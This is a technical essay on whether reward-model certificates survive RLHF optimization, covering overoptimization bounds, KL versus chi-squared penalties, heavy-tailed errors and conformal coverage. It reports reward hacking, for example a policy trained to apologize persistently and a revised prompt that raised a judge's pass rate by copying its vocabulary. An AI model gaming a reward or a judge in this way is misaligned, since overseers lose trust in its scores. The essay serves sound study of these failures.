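# Do guarantees verified on a reward model hold for the policy optimized against it?

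## Reward models, certificates and the shift that optimization causes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that people prefer its answers. People cannot grade every answer that a training run produces, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict human judgement and use its scores instead. Each score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for the judgement developers care about. Developers check the reward model before relying on it, but they can only check it on answers that already exist. Optimizing against the reward model then changes the language model's answers, and the result of the check may not hold for the new ones.

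### From comparisons to a policy

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) divides RLHF into collecting preference data, training the reward model and optimizing the policy. The policy is the language model being trained, which assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. Developers usually begin by fine-tuning a model on example answers. This fine-tuned model writes the responses that people compare. It is also the reference policy, from which researchers measure how far optimization has moved the policy.

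For each prompt x the reference policy writes two responses, and an annotator picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns such choices into scores. It assumes that every response has a numerical reward r and that the chance of preferring response a to response b depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(a preferred to b | x) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

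Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% probability of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a probability of about 73%, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has about 88%. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)). Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves this loss unchanged, so the comparisons don't determine the absolute level of a reward.

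Human labels are expensive, so many experiments use labels from a larger reward model instead. Wolf and colleagues, for instance, used a model with 7 billion parameters to label the data for reward models with 70 million and 160 million. A study's gold reward is whatever it treats as the truth, whether that is human labels, an answer key or a stronger model.

The policy then changes so as to earn a high proxy reward without straying too far from the reference policy π₀. The usual objective is to choose the policy π that maximizes

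E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the average runs over prompts x and the policy's own responses y. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and the old probability of a response, in units called nats. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and the number β sets the price of moving away. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the known exact solution:

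π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

The solution multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that an error of size Δ in the reward difference between two responses therefore changes their relative odds by a factor of exp(Δ/β). With β at 0.1, overrating one response by half a point multiplies its odds relative to the other by about 148. Real training only approximates the ideal solution, so the actual change also depends on the model's capacity and the training procedure.

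Reinforcement learning approaches this optimum step by step. The current policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A simpler method, best-of-n, leaves the model's weights unchanged. It samples n responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest score. Beirami and colleagues proved that best-of-n moves the policy by at most log(n) − (n − 1)/n nats, which is about 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Earlier papers had treated this expression as the exact distance, but it can be far too high. If a model has only two possible, equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, however large n becomes. Their formula for the best-of-n distribution also implies that the density ratio, a response's new probability divided by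 its old one, is never more than n.

### Certificates

A certificate consists of a property of a reward model or policy, the distribution of prompts and responses on which that property was shown to hold, and the probability attached to it. "The reward model ranks 76% of pairs correctly" is not a certificate, because it doesn't specify which pairs it covers.

The simplest kind of guarantee concerns the reward model's average error. Tang, Chen and He (2026) define this error in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* as the mean squared difference between proxy and true reward over the reward model's training distribution. Even when it is small, errors on rare responses can be large. Practitioners usually can't measure it from pairwise labels, so they report ranking accuracy instead. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) define ranking accuracy in *What Makes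 a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* as the share of response pairs, drawn from a stated distribution, that the reward model puts in the same order as the true reward.

A reward model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Among 100 comparisons in which a calibrated model gives its favoured response an 80% chance of being better, that response should be the better one about 80 times. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) measured miscalibration in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* using the expected calibration error. They sorted predictions into ten bins by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averaged the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. Because of this weighting, the average can hide poor calibration in a bin with few predictions.

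Conformal coverage is a guarantee that a safety margin around a prediction will be wide enough for a set share of new cases. Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, use it for engineering problems in which a learned model replaces a slow simulator, such as one that checks the pressure in a water network. To get 90% coverage from 99 held-out cases, one computes how far the truth exceeds the prediction in each, sorts the 99 numbers and takes the 90th smallest as the margin. A new case then lies within the margin with probability at least 90%, averaged over the draw of the held-out cases and the new one. This holds whatever the shape of the errors, but the new case must be exchangeable (statistically interchangeable) with the held-out ones, and a case picked by an optimizer is not. Thind and colleagues therefore separately define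 the selected risk, the probability that the optimizer's output violates the true constraint.

A high-confidence bound on mean cost applies to the finished policy. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, train a cost model to score harmfulness, optimize a policy, and then run a statistical test on data not used in the optimization. They release the policy only if an upper bound on its mean cost is below a threshold, and the probability of releasing a policy whose mean cost exceeds that threshold is at most a chosen δ. The guarantee applies only to the average cost as scored by the learned model, so single responses may still be harmful. If optimization has led the policy to harmful responses that the cost model underrates, the bound on the scores can be valid while the real harm exceeds it.

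### Why the outputs change, and in which direction

Tang and colleagues distinguish two distributions. The reward model's training distribution pairs the labelled prompts with responses from the reference policy, while the policy-induced distribution pairs prompts from actual use with responses from the optimized policy. When they subtract the policy's true value from its value under the reward model, the KL penalty cancels, leaving the reward model's average error on the policy-induced distribution. Accuracy on the training distribution therefore helps only to the extent that it limits error on the policy-induced distribution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the difference in predictive quality between the two distributions the reward-model generalization gap. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the shift as an exponential tilting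 of the reference policy, which is the multiplication by exp(r/β) above.

More comparisons of the reference policy's responses do not necessarily close the gap. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) considers a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons of this kind. Training finds the parameters that fit those responses best. If no parameters reproduce human judgement everywhere, the best fit for a later policy's responses is generally different. The two fits are guaranteed to match only while the two policies are the same, which is typically only at the first step of policy training.

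A reward model can lose accuracy when the data changes for reasons unrelated to optimization. LeVine and colleagues translated English summaries into French, Spanish and German, without selecting the translations for high scores, and the accuracy of an English-trained reward model fell from 72.3% to 65.7%. By contrast, an optimizer selects responses for high scores, so it favors responses that the reward model overrates as well as responses that are good.

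Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows how severe it can be, using an example with one adjustable setting, t, between 0 and 1. The true outcome rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as t goes from 0 to 0.99, then falls back to 0 as t goes from 0.99 to 1. A straight line through the origin, fitted to unlimited data with t chosen at random, has a slope of 0.995 and a mean squared error of about 0.003, which is excellent by the usual standards. Its highest prediction is 0.995, at t = 1, where the true outcome is 0. An optimizer using this model therefore always picks a setting in the bad stretch, which a random test reaches only one time in a hundred. Splitting the data does not help, because a second model fitted to fresh data would be the same line. In a simulation of assigning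 refugees to cities, built so that no assignment could beat a random one, the standard evaluation method still reported employment gains of around 60%.

A less artificial case comes from language models. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Training against it made the policy apologize persistently until the run collapsed. The same problem can occur without training, in best-of-n selection. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that, in robot-control models, selection increasingly favours candidates with over-optimistic scores as n grows.

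Errors in a reward model are dangerous when they fall on responses that the optimizer can reach and will favour. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but the ranking is correct, so optimizing the proxy does no harm. Distance from the reference policy does not measure the danger, because a large error may fall on responses that the reference policy already gives fairly often, and a small shift in probability is then enough to exploit it.

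### Three questions that often run together

Discussions of whether a reward model "holds up" under optimization tend to confuse the reward model's accuracy with the quality of the policy and with changes in what users ask.

Checking whether the reward model is still accurate on the new outputs requires comparing its scores with the gold reward on the policy's own (on-policy) responses. Benchmark accuracy can mislead here even before optimization starts. Razin and colleagues trained one reward model entirely on comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and another entirely on responses from their initial policy. On UltraFeedback pairs, the first was right 76.2% of the time and the second 63.0%. On the initial policy's own responses, the first was right 58.7% of the time and the second 66.0%. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), by contrast, found that a reward's calibration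 carried over to new answers as the policy changed. It checked the reward against an answer key on all 25,600 responses of each training run, and the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps. This is direct evidence about accuracy under optimization, but it comes from a small policy (1.7 billion parameters), short runs and questions with checkable answers.

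An accurate reward model does not guarantee that the policy trained on it will be good by the gold reward. Razin and colleagues compressed their gold reward's scores into a narrower range without changing their order. The resulting reward model had perfect ranking accuracy, but training on it improved the policy more slowly than training on less accurate reward models, because nearly equal scores give the learning algorithm a weak signal. For the first couple of epochs, training on one imperfect proxy even raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. Assessing the policy's quality requires scoring its outputs with something other than the reward model that trained it, as the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends. Such scoring can reveal overoptimization, where the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward stalls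 or falls. A rising proxy score can also be misleading without any loss of quality. Wahi describes a production system in which a revised prompt raised a judge model's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, while the system's precision at finding defects did not change.

Prompts can also change, whether or not the policy does. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) separates prompt shift, where the prompts come from a new distribution, from response shift, where the prompts stay the same but the responses come from a different source. Prompt shift can be studied by varying the prompts while keeping the source of the responses fixed, or by comparing the prompts in real use with those behind the certificate. LeVine and colleagues took the first approach and found that translating only the prompts lowered their reward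 model's accuracy by 2 percentage points, while translating only the responses lowered it by more than 6. They tested one reward model on one summarization dataset, so this is weak evidence that prompt shift is minor in general. The two shifts can also compound. In the analysis by Tang and colleagues, the factor by which training error can grow is at most the product of a prompt factor and a policy factor, so two moderate shifts may together allow a large increase in error.

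Many experiments cannot detect prompt shift. For example, Razin and colleagues obtained nearly identical results on training and test prompts, but both sets came from UltraFeedback. The safety bound of Chittepu and colleagues assumes that prompts keep the same distribution after release. They note that harmful requests may become more common, or that users may reword them to escape detection. If users adapt to the deployed model in this way, the prompts also depend on the policy. Researchers study this feedback loop as performative prediction, and they call a model performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces.

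## Theory: how far an average-error guarantee carries to new outputs

A small average error on the training distribution limits the error after optimization, but the limit loosens as the policy moves away from that distribution. The rate depends on the density ratio between the new outputs and the old ones.

### The change-of-measure bound

Let e(x, y) be the reward model's error on a response, meaning its score minus the true reward. Write E₀ for an average over the reward model's training distribution and E₁ for an average over the policy-induced distribution. The gap between the policy's proxy value and its true value is then E₁[e], which Tang and colleagues rewrite as an average over the training distribution in which each output counts in proportion to its density ratio w:

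E₁[e] = E₀[w · e]

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the two average squares:

|E₁[e]| ≤ √(E₀[w²] · E₀[e²])

The certificate limits E₀[e²], the mean squared error on the training distribution. E₀[w²], the mean squared density ratio, measures how far the policy has moved from that distribution. It equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence, so it is 1 when the two distributions coincide. If it reaches 100, a root-mean-square error of 0.05 on the training distribution allows a gap of up to 0.5.

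The rewriting requires absolute continuity, which means that every output that can arise under the new policy must have had some chance of arising in the training data. Without it, the density ratio is undefined for some outputs and no bound follows. A reward model could then be perfect on its training distribution and wrong by any amount on those outputs. Tang and colleagues also assume that the mean squared ratio is finite. Language models usually meet the first condition for responses, since they give every sequence of tokens positive probability unless the sampler cuts off unlikely tokens. Prompts are less certain to meet it, because some kinds of request may have had no chance of reaching the annotators.

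Even where the condition holds, the bound can be useless for long responses, because the mean squared ratio multiplies across tokens while KL divergence adds. Suppose each of 200 independent tokens contributes a factor of 1.05 to the mean squared ratio. The product is about 17,000, so the bound is about 131 times the root-mean-square error, although the KL divergence is only about 5 nats. With rewards between 0 and 1, the gap can never exceed 1, so the bound is informative here only if the root-mean-square error is below 0.008.

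### How optimization finds a rare error

The bound covers every policy at a given distance, including policies that no optimizer would produce. Whether the real gap comes close to the bound depends on which outputs the optimizer makes more likely.

For the KL-penalized objective the answer follows from the exact solution given earlier, q(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting q into the objective gives, for each prompt,

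E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ q)

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best choice is π = q. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives the maximum as β · log Z averaged over prompts. Because the optimized policy is q, its density ratio is exp(r/β)/Z, which is largest for the outputs with the highest scores, whether or not those scores are correct.

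In a simple example, the reference policy produces a flawed output with probability 0.001. The output's true value is −1, but the reward model predicts 9. All other outputs have true and predicted values of 0. The error on the flawed output is 10, so the mean squared error under the reference policy is 0.001 × 100 = 0.1. At β = 1, the flawed output has weight 0.001 × e⁹, about 8.1, and all other outputs together have weight 0.999. The optimized policy therefore produces the flawed output with probability 8.1/9.1, or about 0.89.

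| β | Flaw's share of the policy | KL divergence (nats) | Actual gap | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 5.8 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.29 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.37 |

At β = 1, the policy's average proxy reward is 8.0 and its average true reward is −0.89. The bound on the gap between these averages is almost exact because Cauchy-Schwarz becomes an equality when the density ratio is proportional to the error, and here a single output accounts for nearly all of both. If the policy had moved equally far towards a rare output that the reward model scored correctly, the bound would be the same but the gap would be close to zero.

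A modest cut in the penalty is also enough to make the flaw go from rare to typical, and flawed outputs become the majority when β falls to about 1.3. Testing the reference policy would not reliably reveal the flaw beforehand, because a sample of 500 outputs contains no instance of it about 61% of the time.

Best-of-n selection limits the density ratio more tightly. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, derive an upper bound of n²/(2n − 1) on the mean squared ratio. The root-mean-square error can therefore grow by a factor of at most 2.9 for n = 16 and 22 for n = 1,000. In the example, best-of-16 returns the flaw 1.6% of the time and best-of-1,000 does so 63% of the time, because a flawed sample is selected whenever at least one appears among the n.

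### Two bounds from 2026

Tang and colleagues include the change-of-measure bound in a broader analysis of what developers measure. Developers estimate a policy's penalized reward from a finite set of prompts with a few responses each, and they often clip the log density ratio in the KL penalty so that rare extreme values don't destabilize training. The difference between this estimate and the policy's true value consists of sampling error, the reward model's error on the new outputs, and clipping error. The theorem assumes rewards between 0 and 1, absolute continuity, a finite mean squared density ratio, and a finite mean log ratio.

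Evaluating more prompts with the same reward model reduces only the sampling error. It doesn't bring the reward model's average score closer to the true reward. To reduce the reward model's contribution to the bound, developers need a better fit on the training distribution or preference data closer to the new policy's outputs. The bound is also hard to use as a certificate because it depends on a training error that developers usually can't measure. When Tang and colleagues split the density ratio into a prompt factor and a policy factor, they take the policy factor at the worst prompt, so a single prompt on which the policy has moved far loosens the whole bound.

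Clipping the log ratio can weaken the penalty on rare errors. With a threshold of 5, the penalty stops rising once an output has become about 148 times more likely than before. In the worked example, the flaw becomes 890 times more likely at β = 1, so clipping would remove part of its penalty. Tang and colleagues suggest setting the threshold at a quantile of the observed log ratios and raising it as the evaluation sample grows.

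Their analysis takes the reward model as given. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* examines how exponential reweighting affects the way the reward is learned, in a setting simple enough to analyse exactly. The inputs are vectors of independent normal variables, and the true reward depends on one hidden direction and has an upper limit. The labels are numerical rewards with bounded noise. A two-layer network first learns the direction and then fits the reward, with extra weight on high-reward examples.

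While the network is still learning the direction, β has to stay above a constant that doesn't grow with the number of dimensions. A lower β concentrates the updates on a few misleading high-reward samples. Once the network has learned the direction, β can be lower, but lowering it increases the possible loss from errors in the fitted reward. In the bound for the more practical scheme, which takes its weights from an earlier proxy, one part of this loss scales as β^(−(1 + d/2)), where d is the number of dimensions spanned by the true direction and those the network uses. With d = 10, halving β can multiply that part by 64, before counting any loss of coverage. Weights taken from the observed labels give a much milder exponent, −1.75 for a reward with ordinary rounded peaks. The proxy's weights can concentrate the fit on a narrow region where the proxy gives high scores, which leaves few effective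 samples.

These exponents are upper limits for Gaussian inputs and an exactly optimized policy, so they don't predict how a language model will behave. They are still a reason to choose β according to the quality of the reward model, because the lowest β that the learning error permits may be higher than the one developers would choose if they knew the true reward.

### What sparse data do to a reward model

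The worked example assumed that the reward model had a flaw. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2025) shows how such errors arise from chance alone when some responses appear only rarely in the preference data. Labels are noisy because the worse response sometimes wins a comparison. This noise averages out over hundreds of comparisons, but with only one or two, a poor response can look excellent and a good one can look poor.

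Optimization favors poor responses whose rewards are overestimated. For any dataset size, Rashidinejad and Tian construct a problem with three possible responses and rewards between 0 and 1, in which more than half of the data concern the best responses. A single unlucky comparison involving a poor response is enough to mislead training. With a probability of at least about 10%, the trained policy's reward is more than 0.15 below that of the best available policy. The result covers several methods that don't use a separate reward model, including direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the policy to the comparisons by treating its log density ratios as rewards. For DPO, the result holds at every strength of the KL penalty.

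Training can also fail because a good response is underrated. In a second construction, the initial model is already the best policy available, but the dataset seldom includes its best response. If that response gets an unlucky label, the model learns to avoid it. Again with a probability of at least about 10%, training lowers the model's true reward by more than 0.1. This failure occurs even in methods that penalize departures from the initial model.

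Both constructions are tiny and were chosen to be difficult cases, so the 10% does not estimate how often real training fails. But they rule out a general guarantee based on closeness to the initial model when the comparisons use responses from other sources. This is common because many developers train on public preference datasets whose responses other models wrote.

### Penalties that follow the density ratio

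A KL penalty averages the logarithm of the density ratio, whereas the change-of-measure bound depends on the square of that ratio. The two can differ greatly for rare outputs. Suppose optimization raises the probability of an output from one in a million to one in a hundred. The KL divergence is 0.08 nats, while the chi-squared divergence is about 100. If the reward model overrates that output by 100 points and scores all others correctly, its mean squared error is 0.01 before optimization, and it overestimates the average reward by 1 point afterward.

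Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue for penalizing the chi-squared divergence instead. For rewards that span a range R, a KL penalty allows density ratios on the order of exp(R/β). Adding a chi-squared penalty lowers the limit to roughly 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the two limits are about 22,000 and 11.

The difference arises because, as Zhang and colleagues note, a pure chi-squared penalty makes the density ratio zero below some threshold score and has it rise linearly from zero above it. If the penalty is β times half the chi-squared divergence, which is nearly the same as β times the KL divergence for small policy changes, the flaw in the worked example gets 1% of the policy's probability at β = 1 instead of 89%.

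In a more realistic version of the example, the true values of all the other outputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model scores them correctly. At β = 1, the KL-penalized policy would average a true reward of 1.0 without the flaw. With the flaw, it gives the misscored output 83% of its probability and averages −0.66. The chi-squared-penalized policy averages 0.80 with the flaw present. The stronger penalty gives up some of the possible improvement to protect against an error that nobody has located.

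Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this protection into a guarantee. They require only that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation, ρ, on outputs of the reference policy. They call it reward hacking if optimizing such a proxy leaves the true reward below that of the reference policy. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their reference averages. The part of the proxy that does not follow the true reward then has variance 1 − ρ², and the Cauchy-Schwarz argument limits how much that part can contribute after a shift of size χ², the chi-squared divergence. The result is

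true improvement ≥ (1/ρ) · (proxy improvement − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²))

Maximizing the right-hand side maximizes the guaranteed improvement in true reward, provided it is above zero. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this framework, gives the corresponding penalty weight in the proxy's original units as σ√(1 − ρ²), where σ is the proxy's standard deviation. A proxy that correlates more closely with the true reward therefore needs a weaker penalty. In the realistic version of the example, the correlation is 0.95, which most developers would welcome, but the bound for the KL-penalized policy is −0.66, almost exactly the actual loss. Computing the bound requires the correlation with the true reward, which developers can only estimate from labels. If the labels miss a rare flaw, the estimate is too high.

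For tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to the distribution of situations the policy reaches as well as the actions it takes. A small change in actions can lead to very different situations, but a penalty on actions alone may barely increase.

Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee that starts from the comparisons themselves. Their algorithm, χPO, changes one line of DPO so that it penalizes both divergences. With n comparisons, its shortfall in true reward against any chosen comparison policy is at most on the order of

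V · exp(2R) · √(C · log(|Π|/δ) / n)

Here R is the largest possible true reward, V bounds the range of the rewards implied by the policies under consideration, |Π| is the number of those policies, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. C is the comparison policy's mean squared density ratio, as in the change-of-measure bound. The guarantee needs good data coverage only for the comparison policy. Methods that just maximize the learned reward generally need coverage of every policy they might produce, because overestimating the reward of any of these policies can lead the method to choose it.

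In one constructed problem, DPO's shortfall falls only as 1/log n even with the best β, while χPO's falls as 1/√n. Going from 100 comparisons to 10,000 therefore cuts DPO's shortfall in half and χPO's to a tenth. No β works well for DPO there, because a small one lets it exploit errors and a large one keeps it too close to the reference policy. In a small summarization experiment, the two methods performed about equally at standard settings, but with a very weak penalty and four passes over the data, χPO won 51.6% of comparisons and DPO won 0.5%.

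The guarantee requires that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the set of policies contain the ideal penalized one, and that the reference policy generated the compared responses. Rashidinejad and Tian's counterexamples break the last condition by drawing the comparisons from a different distribution, and χPO then fails on both kinds of error for a range of penalty strengths. β is also hard to choose, because the best value depends on how well the data cover the comparison policy, which developers don't know in advance.

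Chi-squared penalties are one form of pessimism, the principle of scoring outputs lower when their reward is uncertain. Liu and colleagues apply this principle directly. For each candidate policy, their algorithm finds the reward model that makes the policy look worst relative to a baseline while still fitting the comparisons reasonably well. It then picks the policy with the best worst case. An output that scores high only because data are scarce loses its advantage, since another plausible reward model gives it a low score. Under certain conditions, the procedure reduces to DPO plus a term that trains the policy to imitate a baseline, such as the preferred responses in the dataset.

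The shortfall of this method also shrinks as 1/√n for any policy that the data cover. Coverage is measured by comparing average error under the chosen policy with root-mean-square error on the data, for the worst reward model in the class. This can be a less strict requirement than a bound on density ratios. If all the reward models in the class generalize in a regular way, for instance because they are linear in known features, data on some responses constrain the scores of others, so coverage can be good even where density ratios are large. But the bound's constant factor includes (1 + exp(R))², where R is the range of the rewards. This term is about 22,000 when R is 5, so the theorem shows how fast the shortfall shrinks but doesn't give a usable number for a real dataset.

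Huang and colleagues dispute that the theory carries over to practice. The equivalence with the simpler procedure requires the class of reward models to satisfy a condition related to convexity, which they consider unrealistic for language models. They show that without convexity, DPO with an imitation term can fail to compete with a well-covered policy.

No form of pessimism helps with good responses that the data barely cover. It lowers their estimated value as well as that of bad ones, and the guarantees compare the resulting policy only with policies that the data cover well. Rashidinejad and Tian therefore combine a pessimistic objective with a second mechanism, which adjusts preference labels during training so that untrustworthy comparisons have less and less influence on the policy. Training then has to trade off protection against overvaluing bad responses and undervaluing good ones.

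### Heavy-tailed errors

The results so far assume that the error has a finite mean square. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examine what a KL penalty can achieve when extreme errors are more common. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

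The construction raises the probability of a reward above t to c/t, which adds at least about c to the average reward. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t) · log(1/p), where p is the original probability of exceeding t. Suppose p = t⁻³, c = 10 and t = 1,000,000. The new policy produces an extreme output once in 100,000 responses. Its average proxy reward rises by more than 10, and its KL divergence is about 0.0003 nats. A larger t reduces the divergence further. With an exponential tail, p = e⁻ᵗ, the same increase in reward requires close to 10 nats however large t becomes.

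Such a policy behaves like the reference policy almost all the time, so if the true reward is light-tailed, its average stays near the reference policy's while the average proxy reward rises sharply. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They don't claim that training must produce such a policy, since many other policies also have high proxy rewards and the outcome depends on how training proceeds. A bounded reward rules the problem out, but it can introduce another error if the true stakes are unbounded, as in financial trading.

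Kwa and colleagues prove that the true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens if the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit. Without independence, light tails are not enough. In one of their counterexamples, the true reward is normal with standard deviation 1. The error is normal with standard deviation 2 for responses whose true reward is between −1 and 1, and zero for all others, so the proxy is unbiased at every level of true reward. The highest proxy scores then come almost entirely from these middling responses when they have large positive errors, and selecting for ever higher scores no longer makes the average true reward grow without limit.

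To see which case applies, Kwa and colleagues measured the scores of two open reward models. Scores from Starling 7B-alpha on 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked approximately normal, but its scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward, with a KL divergence of 13 nats. This suggests that these models have light-tailed errors, though the search covered a tiny share of possible sequences and the tail of the score is only indirect evidence about the tail of the error. Since overoptimization still occurs with reward models, Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between error and true reward is the more likely cause.

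The change-of-measure bound shows that a chi-squared penalty can control even heavy-tailed errors, as long as their mean square is finite. In the numerical example above, the shift with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about 100 million, so a chi-squared penalty would block it. Zhang and colleagues reply to Kwa and colleagues with a more general version, using Rényi divergences, a family that gives large density ratios more weight than KL does. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of the mean squared density ratio. For rewards whose tails fall at least as fast as exp(−t^θ), up to constants, with θ possibly well below 1, they prove that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence allows only a finite rise in the average proxy reward. Growth is also limited under best-of-n, where the average reward rises at most in proportion to (log n)^(1/θ).

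These results limit how far the proxy reward can inflate, but they don't guarantee that the true reward improves. The bound also stays above zero when the policy hasn't changed, so it is loose for small shifts. In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on the reward model, Zhang and colleagues found that higher-order Rényi penalties kept the proxy closer to the gold reward than a KL penalty did. They had to create the heavy tails because common open reward models appear roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts, which is consistent with the earlier measurements.

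The upper tail also matters when scores are bounded. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) rescales proxy scores to lie between 0 and 1 and calls a tail heavy if many of the reference policy's responses score close to the maximum, and light if such responses are exponentially rare. Kwa and colleagues use a different definition, under which no bounded score can be heavy-tailed. Because the tail's shape varies by prompt, the paper uses it to set how optimistic or pessimistic response selection should be for each prompt. An average error over the whole training distribution cannot capture this variation.

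## Theory: coverage and safety certificates when an optimizer picks the outputs

The bounds on average error depend on quantities developers can rarely measure, such as the reward model's mean squared error or its correlation with the true reward. Conformal prediction requires neither, but its margin is valid only for new cases exchangeable with the held-out ones, which an optimizer's outputs are not. Researchers have tried to restore the guarantee by reweighting the held-out cases, limiting how far the policy moves, and testing the optimizer's own outputs.

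### Why the margin holds for random cases

In the earlier example, the 90% margin was the 90th smallest of 99 held-out errors. Statisticians call this procedure split conformal prediction because it splits the data into one part for fitting the model and another for computing the errors. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives a short proof that it works. If the 99 held-out cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, which puts it within the margin.

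The proof does not depend on the model's quality. A worse model gets a wider margin, but coverage is 90% either way. We also can't tell from the margin which cases fall outside it. They may be scattered evenly, or they may all lie in one region where an optimizer tends to pick its outputs.

Coverage can fall far under best-of-n selection. Suppose the reward model overrates 10% of the reference policy's responses by more than the margin and scores all of these above the rest. Best-of-n then returns an overrated response if any of the n samples is overrated, which happens 34% of the time for n = 4 and 81% of the time for n = 16. The rate would stay at 10% if overrated responses were equally common among high and low scores, but a coverage guarantee can't be used to tell which case holds.

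Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, named the general problem feedback covariate shift. Their example is an engineer who measures the fitness of some proteins, trains a model on the measurements, and looks for a new protein with high predicted fitness. The measurements determine the model and therefore which new proteins the engineer considers, but the true fitness of any given protein stays the same. The input distribution also changes in ordinary covariate shift, but *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) explains that the new distribution in that case does not depend on which data are drawn.

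RLHF has the same structure, with preference labels in place of fitness measurements. A developer can stop the policy's outputs from depending on the calibration data by calibrating on labelled responses that were not used to train the reward model or the policy. This leaves only ordinary covariate shift. The dependence returns if the margin influences the optimizer's choices, as it does when the optimizer may choose only outputs that pass a check based on the model and its margin.

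### Exact coverage, any selected risk

Thind and colleagues study that last arrangement. Their optimizer looks for the cheapest design that satisfies a surrogate constraint, a learned model that replaces a slow simulator. Their theorems and tests concern engineering designs, not language models, but a reward model is also a learned substitute that an optimizer optimizes against.

A simple construction proves that coverage on random designs places no limit on the risk of the design an optimizer selects. A design is a point (u, v) in the unit square, and it is safe if u + v is at most 1. The surrogate ignores u and accepts any v up to 1, so its error is u. When designs are random, this error is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the 90% margin is about 0.9. Once engineers add this margin, the optimizer may use only designs with v up to 0.1.

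Every objective in the construction rewards a larger v, so the optimizer always picks v = 0.1. Some objectives also reward a smaller u, which leads to the safe design (0, 0.1). Others reward a larger u, which leads to the unsafe design (1, 0.1), where u + v = 1.1. The selected risk equals the share of objectives that reward a larger u. That share can be anything from 0 to 1, while coverage on random designs stays exactly at the promised level. Requiring 99% coverage doesn't help, because it only moves the unsafe design to about (1, 0.01).

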